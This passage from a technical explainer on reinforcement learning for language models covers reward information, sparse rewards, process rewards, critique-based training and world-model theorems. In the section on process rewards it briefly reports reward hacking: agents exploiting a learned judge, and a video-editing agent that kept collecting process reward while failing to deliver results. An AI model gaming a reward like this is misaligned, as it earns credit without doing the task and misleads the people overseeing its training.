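| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning (% correct) | Supervised learning (% correct) |
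|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

How much the model improved is unclear. The paper's text gives the untrained model a score of 76 per cent, so training 13 parameters would have added 15 points. But its main table gives the same model 88.2 per cent before training, which leaves a gain of about 3 points. Against that baseline, supervised training made the model worse. The 76 per cent figure may be a mistake, since it matches the table's entry for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The table's baselines come from another research group, though, and a different prompt can change such scores. Whichever baseline is right, reinforcement learning beats supervised learning by 8 points with 13 trained parameters and by 11 points with 120.

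GSM8K leaves little room for improvement if the model starts at 88 per cent. Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and used six tests, and these results are more convincing:

| Trainable parameters | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

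Training just 13 parameters gave the model about two thirds of the average improvement it got from full training, and training 196 gave it 87 per cent. But Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. The researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger models also needed fewer trainable parameters than smaller ones, which makes sense if this training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

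### Guarantees from short updates

A short update also makes it possible to prove that a model has learned more than its training problems. There are only about $2^C$ different updates that one can describe in $C$ bits. If the number of training problems is large compared with $C$, it is very unlikely that any of these updates did well on them by luck. Leaving out some smaller terms, accuracy on new problems of the same kind should fall short of accuracy on the training problems by no more than

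$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of training problems.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this idea to a model with 4 billion parameters. Their mathematics update took 7,726 bits to describe, and they had 456,285 training problems, so the formula gives a gap of 7.7 percentage points. An adapter with 3 million parameters of 16 bits each would give a gap of about 600 points, which guarantees nothing.

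Separate models for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries received updates of between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The accuracy guaranteed with 95 per cent confidence was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below what the trained model achieved. These guarantees apply only to new problems from the same source, and nobody has shown that such short updates work as well on much larger models.

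Zhu and colleagues obtained these short updates from rewards only indirectly. They first trained a larger adapter by reinforcement learning. They then trained a tiny adapter to match the larger one's predictions at every token, a method called distillation, and rounded its parameters to five possible values. The resulting models kept 84 to 97 per cent of the original accuracy. When the researchers trained the tiny adapter directly on rewards, the guarantees were 15 per cent lower on average. So a few thousand bits can encode a useful skill for a model that already has a lot of knowledge, but finding those bits may take a richer signal or a larger adapter.

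### Why a few bits can be the right ones

Morris and colleagues attribute their results to how relevant the information is that a model learns from. A written solution contains the method, but also the author's phrasing, layout and variable names. A model that learns by copying can't tell which of these matter, so it has to store them all. A reward carries far less information, but it depends only on whether the answer was right. Over many attempts, the features that lead to right answers are rewarded consistently, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

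The researcher Beren Millidge made a similar argument in July 2026. Pretraining provides an enormous number of bits, but most concern how a text continues, and few concern how to succeed at a particular task. He points out that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts usually works less well than a policy gradient, although it gives the model a target at every token. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts were kept, and *sft v rl* shows that this provides at most about one bit per attempt. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the two methods make the same update on fresh attempts, so the policy gradient's advantage must come from something else, such as learning from failures.

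Tan and colleagues offer better evidence. They trained identical adapters on three-digit addition by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning until both reached about 94 or 95 per cent accuracy. They then measured how much more predictable the training answers had become than comparable answers the model had never seen. After correcting for differences in difficulty, they found that the model had stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples after supervised training and about 57 after reinforcement learning, none of which it needed for the task.

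They also hid secrets in another set of training problems, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 per cent of the information in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none of either. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the training set, the model guessed it at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts. It never guessed an eight-digit code, so it could not earn a reward for one.

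A few relevant bits are enough only if the model already produces good answers some of the time. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a pretrained model, Olmo-3-7B, on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent when it was forced to begin every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent. The researchers chose this opening from 20 to which the model gave a high probability, picking the one that led to the most consistent answers. Choosing one option out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, and this choice required no rewards or known correct answers.

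Reinforcement learning seems to select much the same opening. In the researchers' own runs, it raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same text, the original and trained models made similar predictions after the first two tokens. Longer answers alone don't explain the improvement, since some other openings led to answers that were twice as long but less accurate.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the effect. Late in Olmo's pretraining, its developers had included many worked examples of reasoning, and 83 per cent of these began with "Okay". The researchers retrained the model from an earlier stage with "chicken" in place of "okay" throughout the data. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening word rose from 2.4 to 37.2 per cent. When they also changed the data so that "Okay" introduced questions, a model made to begin with "Okay" wrote a new question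 instead of solving the one it was given, and its accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent. The few bits that select an opening are useful only because training on billions of tokens has already connected that opening to a way of reasoning.

Two other papers have similar findings. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an adapter learned to match the predictions of a model trained by reinforcement learning, using less than 0.5 per cent as many parameters as the model. After only 100 problems, it reached that model's accuracy on two mathematics tests, for all four pairs of models tested. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compared models that started with different chances of showing a target behaviour. With sparse rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 3.9 per cent failed to learn the behaviour, while one that started at 26.6 per cent, after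 supervised training, learned it. Both learned it with dense rewards.

The limit on how many bits a reward can carry doesn't fully explain the failure at 3.9 per cent. If the model's chance of earning a reward was also 3.9 per cent, each attempt could have carried up to 0.24 bits, so learning should have been slow but not impossible. The amount of noise in the updates probably matters too. A smaller model that started at 0.3 per cent failed even with dense rewards.

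### Where the ceiling does not apply

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but other rewards can carry more. A mark from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits. If the model receives a separate pass or fail for each of $T$ steps, *sft v rl* shows that the limit rises to $T$ bits. The model can reach this limit when the right answer is a random string of zeros and ones and it learns after each digit whether it guessed correctly. It then knows the entire string after one attempt. With only a pass or fail at the end, a string of 20 digits would take about half a million guesses on average.

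Such examples are unusually favourable, because frequent rewards can also be almost entirely predictable, as the laundry robot's are. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Denser feedback helps only if it depends on something the agent needs to know and doesn't already.

The ceiling also doesn't count the information in the agent's observations. When a language model runs a program, it sees error messages and output, and a robot sees thousands of camera images in a single episode. In these cases, the engineer who lost her model couldn't rebuild it from the passes and fails alone, because the agent's actions also depended on what it observed. Some of that information can affect the update. If a robot sees a twisted sleeve, straightens it and later earns a reward, a policy gradient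 makes the robot more likely to straighten the next twisted sleeve.

But a plain policy gradient doesn't use most of this information, because it never trains the agent to predict what it will see. If the shirt slips in an unexpected way and the episode fails, the robot becomes less likely to repeat what it did, but it doesn't directly learn how shirts slip. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that its count may apply only to policy gradient methods, and that an agent could learn much more from each episode by training a world model on its observations, which is close to what LeCun proposes.

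A more basic reason not to treat the ceiling as a limit on skill is that an agent can improve by working out the consequences of rules it already has. If DeepMind lost AlphaZero but kept the rules of Go, the training program and the random numbers, it could rebuild AlphaZero without any list of wins and losses, because the rules determine who won each game. By this count, AlphaZero received no information from outside during its training, yet it discovered new openings. Mathematics is similar, since a proof checker only applies fixed rules.

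The ceiling therefore limits how many outside facts an agent can learn from its rewards, but not how much it can improve through practice. A model can become very good at Go or formal proofs with few or no outside facts. It can't work out a stranger's secret code without them, and a robot can't work out from first principles how a particular fabric will fall. LeCun's complaint that rewards carry too little information is much stronger for the physical world than for mathematics, where reinforcement learning has had some of its greatest successes.

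### Does training on rewards make models narrower?

Ord proposed that the lack of information in rewards would limit the breadth of what a model learns. A model that learns to predict internet text also learns about fashion, Ming dynasty politics and thousands of other subjects its developers never had in mind. Reinforcement learning can produce extraordinary skill at the tasks that earn rewards, but Ord expected it to bring fewer surprising new abilities elsewhere. He cited DeepMind's early game-playing agents, for which learning one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another.

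The hidden codes illustrate how this could happen. Supervised training taught the model facts it had no other use for, while reinforcement learning did not. Most of a language model's general knowledge is incidental in the same way, because nobody chose the individual facts as training goals.

Skills may carry over to other tasks more easily than facts do. Wang and colleagues chose Olmo's opening using only mathematics problems, but that opening also improved the model's programming. The opening they chose for Qwen3-14B improved that model's mathematics but not its programming. A few bits can have broad effects if they select a general habit, such as working through a problem before answering, though how broad the effects are depends on what the model learned earlier.

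Later frontier models are much better at mathematics and programming, but this doesn't test Ord's prediction well. Developers train models heavily on those subjects and have also changed how they pretrain them. If a new model has an unexpected ability, outsiders usually can't tell which kind of training produced it.

Zhu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They calculated guaranteed accuracies for each of the four models they had trained on different subjects, testing each model on the other three. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guarantee was higher than the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped with every other subject and raised the figure for general knowledge by 25.9 points. But training on database queries lowered the figure for mathematics by 4 points.

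This is evidence against a strong version of Ord's prediction, in which training on rewards would help only with the rewarded tasks. But some of the transfer may be superficial. The mathematics and general-knowledge tests both required the model to put its final answer in a box, so a model could improve on one by learning the format from the other. The experiment also used a single small model, gave each version only 200 training steps before distillation, and tested four subjects, all with checkable answers. Ord's prediction was about the thousands of subjects that developers don't train on or test.

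## Learning when rewards are rare

Suppose an agent must make ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, to open a lock. It gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. There are $4^{10}$ possible sequences, so an agent that picks at random succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. Nine correct choices and one wrong one earn the same 0 as ten wrong choices, so a failure doesn't show the agent which choices to change.

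Such tasks can be hard because it is difficult to find any reward at all (exploration) or to work out which actions earned it (credit assignment). The lock is almost purely an exploration problem, because once it opens, the agent only has to repeat what it did. But suppose the agent makes 100 choices in each attempt, and only ten of them affect the lock. The agent is no less likely to open it by chance, but it now also has to work out which ten choices mattered.

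If the lock clicked after each right choice, the agent would make at most 30 mistakes before opening it. Researchers have tried many ways to give agents similar feedback, and each depends on something the lock alone doesn't provide.

### Sparse rewards and sparse information

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rarity of rewards is not what makes credit assignment hard. If we add 1 to every reward, the agent at the lock gets a reward at every step, but it is no closer to finding the code. They think the real obstacle is a lack of information about how actions affect the return, which they measure as

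$$I(A;Z\mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(Z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z\mid s)\big)\right]$$

$Z$ is the return that follows an action. $p(Z\mid s)$ is the distribution of returns from state $s$ under the agent's policy, and $p(Z\mid s,a)$ is the distribution once the agent has chosen action $a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero if they are the same. Its average is the number of bits of information that an action provides about the return.

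The reward gives a random agent about two millionths of a bit of information about the first choice on the lock, because choosing correctly only raises its chance of success from 1 in 1,048,576 to 1 in 262,144. After nine correct choices, the reward gives 0.81 bits about the tenth, but a random agent hardly ever gets that far.

This measure differs from the entropy ceiling on rewards. If a coin toss decided the reward, the reward would have one bit of entropy per attempt, but the agent's actions would reveal nothing about the reward. Arumugam and colleagues call a task information-sparse if their measure is tiny for every policy the agent might start with, so the same lock can be hopeless for one agent and easy for another that already knows most of the code. Arumugam and colleagues do not say how to build the measure into a learning algorithm.

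### Curricula and critics

A teacher who knows the code could set the first nine choices and leave the last one to the agent, which would succeed a quarter of the time. Once the agent had learned that choice, the teacher could set only the first eight, and so on. At about four attempts per stage, the agent would learn the whole code in about 40 attempts. Much of the information comes from the teacher, who decides where each attempt begins.

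Developers of language models have a specific reason to choose problems of medium difficulty. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that makes several attempts at each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the baseline and the model learns nothing. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the probability of this as

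$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

for $N$ attempts with a pass rate of $p$. With eight attempts, it is 0.8 per cent at a pass rate of one half and 92 per cent at a pass rate of 1 per cent. The exact target hardly matters, since any pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7 wastes less than 6 per cent of the groups.

A curriculum needs a supply of problems at the right level, and what the agent learns from the easy ones must help with the hard ones. Practising on easier locks would not help it open a harder one with a different code.

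A critic helps with credit assignment but not with finding the first reward. Until the lock opens, every reward is zero, so the critic predicts zero everywhere. After the first success, the simple critic described earlier raises its estimate only for the state just before the last choice. Each later success raises the estimate one choice further back, so the agent has to open the lock ten times before the first choice gets any credit. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a critic for a language model uses a lot of memory.

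### Novelty bonuses and unpredictable noise

A novelty bonus, the kind of intrinsic reward described earlier, helps only a little on the lock. An agent that never repeats a sequence still needs about 524,000 attempts on average. The bonus helps much more in a building where each new room brings the agent closer to the exit, so its usefulness depends on unfamiliar situations leading towards the reward.

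In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues placed a simulated agent in a room with up to two objects and gave it no task. A world model learned to predict the effects of the agent's actions, and a second network learned to predict the world model's errors. The agent favoured actions it expected to cause large errors. It first learned how its own movements changed its view, then paid attention to the objects, and eventually gathered them together. What it had learned also helped it locate and recognise objects.

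However, an agent that seeks errors will also seek things nobody can predict, which researchers call the white-noise problem. Suppose the laundry robot works next to a television showing static. Its prediction error for falling cloth starts at 10 and drops to 1 with practice, while its error for the static stays at 5. The robot then earns a larger bonus by watching television than by handling clothes.

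Haber and colleagues describe a less obvious version. Suppose the world model has to work out from the images how hard the agent pushed an object. If the agent pushes the object straight into the floor, the object won't move however hard the push, so the images can't show the force and the model's error never goes away.

One fix, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues explored, is to reward the robot for improving its predictions instead of for making prediction errors. The robot then earns nothing for watching static, because it never gets better at predicting it, and stops earning a bonus for cloth once it has mastered it. But the robot has to practise for a while before it can measure improvement.

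Deepak Pathak and colleagues instead made the world model predict an abstract description of each image. They trained the encoder to help identify which action the agent had taken, so it didn't need to encode details that the agent's actions didn't affect. LeCun's encoder discards unpredictable details for a similar reason. Pathak's method may still fail if the robot has the remote control, because its actions then change what the screen shows.

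### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward scores each step of a solution, which makes it the closest equivalent to a click. An outcome reward scores only the final result. Process rewards usually come from a second model, called a process reward model, which estimates the probability $q$ that a step is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using $\log q$ as the reward, so a step with $q = 0.9$ earns −0.11 and one with $q = 0.1$ earns −2.3. Unlike potential-based shaping, such rewards can change which policy is best.

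Training the judge is expensive if people have to label every step. A computer can instead finish the solution many times from each step and count how often the answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computing and that the count does not always reflect whether the step itself is correct. A model can recover from a bad step and still reach the right answer.

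The best-known negative report on process rewards comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which tried them early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. The company also wrote that using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the agent earns reward without doing the task well, and that the judge then needs retraining.

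DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without process rewards, using simple rules that checked the answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same pretrained model, scored 39.2 per cent.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that edits videos. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often failed to deliver a result, so 44.1 per cent of its attempts ended prematurely, compared with 0.3 per cent under outcome rewards alone. The researchers then reduced the weight of the process reward during training. On three kinds of task, the agent did about as well as with outcome rewards alone (0.568 against 0.559).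 On the fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 under outcome rewards alone.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a clearer success with agents that analyse data. When the agent received only outcome rewards, its choices became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. Adding process rewards kept its choices more varied, and it continued to improve.

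Smaller models are also becoming good judges. *Inducing Process Supervision* trained a model with 4 billion parameters to check each step of a solution and then decide whether the final answer was right. It was rewarded only for the final decision, but checking the steps accurately helped it decide. After training on 3,200 solutions, it scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct or Claude-4.7-Opus scored when simply asked to judge.

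*VeriGate* (2026) points out that a process reward model is a learned model with errors that an agent can exploit, while a trustworthy checker of final answers is hard to game. Reward hacking is therefore a real danger, as DeepSeek reported, but the video experiment suggests that developers can limit it by relying on the outcome reward later in training.

### Turning ordinary text into rewards

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid the need for a judge by using ordinary text. The model reads part of a document, writes a chain of reasoning, called a thought, and then predicts the next token. The reward is

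$$r = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $c$ is the thought. The first term uses the model's prediction after the thought. The second uses the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model without the thought. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is $\log 4$, or two bits. A thought that lowers this probability gets a negative reward. The model writes several thoughts at the same place, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

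Any token in any document can supply such a reward, and the size of the reward measures how much the thought helped. But generating the thoughts takes so much computation that the researchers used only one randomly chosen token per document.

The first test of RLP used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters. RLP raised its average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. In a separate experiment, ordinary pretraining used the same amount of computing as RLP and 35 times as much text, but RLP still scored higher, at 43.4 compared with 38.0.

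In a larger model, with 12 billion parameters, RLP's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both versions went through the same further training. Later training might therefore have produced much of the early gain even without RLP. The method also needs a model whose thoughts sometimes help, and text where thinking is useful. For example, it couldn't find the code to a lock if no document contained a clue to it.

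### Written feedback

Written feedback can identify one mistake among thousands of possible ones. Song and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using critiques from a much larger Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The smaller model attempted a problem, read the critique and tried again. The goal was for it to do well without a critique, since users want a good answer the first time.

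The researchers tried two methods. In the first, they trained the model to produce its revised answer directly from the original question. They compared the reward for each revision with the average reward for the first attempts, so the model could still learn when every revision was correct. In the second, they trained the model to predict the critique, in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. The second method resembles LeCun's proposal to learn by predicting rich data, except that another model has to write the data. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct:

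| Test | Before training | Reward only | Learning from revised answers | Learning to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains are huge on puzzles that closely resemble the training problems and modest in competition mathematics. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, the first method did much worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about 29 times as large as the learner, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model.

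Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, studied how much critiques speed up learning. They trained a small model to write instructions for a larger one that they left unchanged. The reward was the larger model's accuracy when it followed the instructions. In one version, the small model also saw a selection of earlier instructions with their scores and written critiques of the larger model's mistakes:

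| Task | Steps to converge, reward only | Steps with critiques | Accuracy, reward only | Accuracy with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking nested brackets | 195 | 102 | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 180 | 75 | 62.5% | 65.4% |

The differences in final accuracy are well within the margin of error, because each task had fewer than 50 evaluation examples. The increase in speed is larger, but the critiques may not account for all of it, because the small model was also given its earlier instructions and their scores. Counting training steps also leaves out the work of writing the critiques. Sayana and colleagues did not use critiques in their experiments on tool use.

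### Distilling feedback into the model

Hübotter and colleagues use the same model as both learner and teacher. In one of their examples, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then rereads its own code with this comment in its prompt, and gives a lower probability to the part that included $n$. Training moves the original model, which hasn't seen the comment, towards these new probabilities. The update for each token depends on

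$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same number, but this method can leave most tokens alone and discourage only the mistake.

The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), reached 48.8 per cent accuracy with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. It gained little on small models and did worse than GRPO on one with 1.5 billion parameters, so it needs a model that can already make good use of feedback. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the numbers for all tokens into one number per answer, which means part of the benefit came from basing that number on more information.

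SDPO can also learn before its first success, because a failed program still produces error messages. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling from the original model.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found a serious weakness in the main programming result. The original experiment had trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back only some of the checks on each program. They divided the problems into separate training and test sets and repeated the comparison four times for each of three models. The table shows the change in accuracy on unseen problems, in percentage points:

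| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO improved a lot on its training problems but produced fewer distinct solutions to them, which suggests memorisation. Its gains also didn't transfer to other subjects. After training on chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B scored 77.7 per cent in chemistry with SDPO and 68.9 per cent with GRPO, but its average on the other four subjects fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment on very hard problems, where the only aim was to solve those problems.

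*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for a closely related method, in which the teacher sees a reference solution instead of an error message. The paper found little sign that the teacher's probabilities changed most where the learner had made a mistake, and the changes did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The proposed explanation is that finding a mistake takes reasoning, which a teacher cannot do when it only assigns probabilities to the learner's words.

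The same models did better when the researchers asked them to write a critique first. Working from the reference solution, Qwen3-1.7B identified a place near a real error in about a fifth of its wrong answers, and the much stronger GPT-5.2 did so in about three fifths. With a critique in its prompt, the teacher lowered the probability of the mistaken passage and more often favoured words such as "Wait" and "But", which models use when they start to correct themselves.

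Showing the teacher a full solution can even do harm. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites evidence that such teachers discourage models from reconsidering their reasoning. The learner needs to reconsider because, unlike the teacher, it hasn't seen the answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, likewise lists full solutions as harmful for reasoning models and critiques of specific errors as helpful. It also lists messages from running code as helpful, but it was published before Adhinarta and colleagues' results.

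Maniparambil and colleagues have trained models on such critiques only at a small scale, with 320 logic puzzles and 100 training steps. Adding critiques gave better results on unfamiliar kinds of problem than either GRPO alone or a teacher given only the solution. The learner got most of this benefit even when it wrote the critiques itself, but it always had the reference solution.

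## How much of the world a reward maximiser has to learn

Suppose an agent has learned, through plain rewards, curricula or critiques, to collect as much reward as its world allows. It must know something about that world, but perhaps not much. According to several theorems from 2025 and 2026, how much it must know depends mainly on whether it pursues a single reward or can take on many different goals.

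### One reward and 200 bits

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1, so $n-1$ of them are free to vary, and the whole world has $nm(n-1)$ free probabilities. The reward depends only on the state, and the policy picks one action for each state.

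Now imagine an observer who knows nothing about the probabilities and then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove that the observer gains exactly

$$I = n\log_2 m$$

bits of information about the world. With 100 states and four actions, this comes to 200 bits. The same world has 39,600 free probabilities, so recording even one binary digit for each would take 198 times as much space. The gap widens as the world grows. With 1,000 states, the policy holds 2,000 bits and the world has about 4 million free probabilities.

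The proof uses a symmetry. Suppose two policies are identical except that one tugs at a crumpled shirt and the other shakes it. For any world in which the tugging policy is optimal, there is another world in which the effects of tugging and shaking crumpled shirts are swapped. The shaking policy gets the same results in the second world as the tugging policy gets in the first, so it is optimal there. The swap pairs up worlds one to one and preserves volume, so each policy is optimal in an equally large share of all possible worlds.

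Two policies could also tie, for instance if tugging and shaking had identical effects, but the worlds where this happens take up no volume. The difference between two policies' returns is a very smooth (real analytic) function of the probabilities, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues construct a world in which the returns differ, which rules out the first case. There are $m^n$ policies, so learning which one is optimal leaves one part in $m^n$ of the possible worlds, which amounts to $\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$ bits of information.

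A table that lists one of four actions for each of 100 states takes exactly 200 bits to store. The theorem shows that none of this space is wasted, because in almost every world each entry depends on facts about that world. Harwood and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal agent needs. That term overstates what the table contains, since nobody could use a list of choices alone to predict what happens after a tug.

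Pass-or-fail rewards could also supply these 200 bits. An agent that learned about this world only from such rewards would need at least 200 of them, because each carries at most one bit. LeCun may therefore be right that a reward carries little information, but an agent may need only a little information to maximise reward. A real household has far more than 100 states, and an agent there can't learn a separate choice for each.

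### Different rewards, different facts

The formula does not contain the reward, so any reward that varies between states gives the same number of bits. The reward does determine which facts those bits describe.

This is easiest to see with an agent that cares only about the next state, a case the theorem covers as long as the agent might start anywhere. Suppose a shirt can be in a heap, flat or folded, and the robot can either tug at it or try to fold it straight away. Starting from a heap, the probabilities are:

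| Action | Still a heap | Flat | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tug | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fold | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the robot is rewarded for a flat shirt, it should tug, and an observer learns that tugging is more likely than folding to flatten the heap. If it is rewarded for a folded shirt, it should fold, and the observer learns that folding is more likely to produce one. Each choice reveals only one of these facts, which is one bit. An agent that looks further ahead also compares the values of the next states, but each choice still reveals one bit.

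An engineer therefore can't make an optimal agent hold more information by writing a more elaborate reward. In this setting, a reward with twenty weighted terms leads to a policy with as many bits as a reward of 1 for one state and 0 for the rest. This limit also applies to LeCun's intrinsic cost if the agent minimises a fixed cost that depends only on the state. The more elaborate reward may still be easier to learn from, and it may be a better statement of the goal.

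### What the theorem assumes

The exact figure depends on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and its probabilities don't change.
- The agent always sees the full state.
- The reward depends on the state alone and differs between at least two states.
- The policy is optimal, never chooses at random and has no memory.
- The observer starts with a uniform prior over possible worlds, or with another prior that treats the names of the actions as interchangeable.

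The assumption about the prior matters a great deal in practice. Someone who knows some basic physics already expects a pull to the left to move the shirt left, so learning that the optimal policy pulls left gives them little new information. Harwood and colleagues show that $n\log_2 m$ is an upper limit for other priors.

Exact optimality is also a strong requirement. A policy that earns 99 per cent of the possible return can make bad choices in states it rarely visits, so it may hold much less information about them. Harwood and colleagues leave how much less to future work.

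### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

An agent that can follow many different instructions has to know more about its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, one can work out the probabilities of its world from its choices between goals alone.

Suppose we want to know the probability $p$ that a tug flattens a crumpled shirt. We offer the robot two ways to succeed. In both, it raises an arm and then tugs at crumpled shirts 100 times, with unlimited time to find the next crumpled shirt after each tug. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if at most $k$ of the tugs flatten a shirt. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if more than $k$ do. The robot commits itself with its first movement, so we can stop watching once it has raised an arm.

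If $p$ is 0.3, the most even split falls at about 30 flat shirts. An optimal robot raises its right arm for every $k$ up to 29 and its left arm from 30 upwards. We can therefore work out $p$ from the point at which it switches, without ever seeing it touch a shirt. We can repeat this for every state, action and next state to get the whole table of probabilities.

Richens and colleagues don't require the agent to be optimal. They require a regret bound, which means that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The depth $d$ is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in order, and 100 tugs correspond to a depth of 201. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

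$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this guarantees an error of no more than about 0.05. The actual error in this example would be at most about 0.01, because a robot that met the bound would have to switch at 29, 30 or 31. For any $\delta$ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. An agent that fails often but still meets the bound on very long tasks must therefore hold accurate information about its world.

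A reward maximiser can still be ignorant of rare events. If a tug tears the shirt once in 1,000 attempts, the most likely result of 100 attempts is no tears at all. A robot that faces only goals of this length can make exactly the same choices as if shirts never tore, even though the rare tears may matter a lot to the shirts' owner.

The theorem covers all goals up to the given depth, but the proof uses only about 100 per transition in this example. A world with 100 states and four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so recovering the whole table of transition probabilities takes about 4 million goals. Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural. Each goal is close to a direct question about one probability, so it is not very surprising that an agent that can answer them all well has the whole table. Richens and colleagues think that other sets of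 simple tasks would also work, but the theorem doesn't establish this for ordinary chores.

They tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had learned from a record of random movement, and the researchers measured the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
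| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

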